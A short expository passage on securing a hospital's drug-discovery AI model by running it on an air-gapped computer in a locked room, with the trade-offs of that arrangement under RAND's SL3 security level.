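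If only a few researchers use the drug-discovery model, the hospital could run it on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, an option that a frontier developer serving millions of users doesn't have. RAND accepts this arrangement at SL3 if nobody can bring storage devices in or take them out. No cloud administrator could then reach the model, but the researchers would have to walk to the room to use it, and the hospital would have to maintain the computer and guard it against its own staff.
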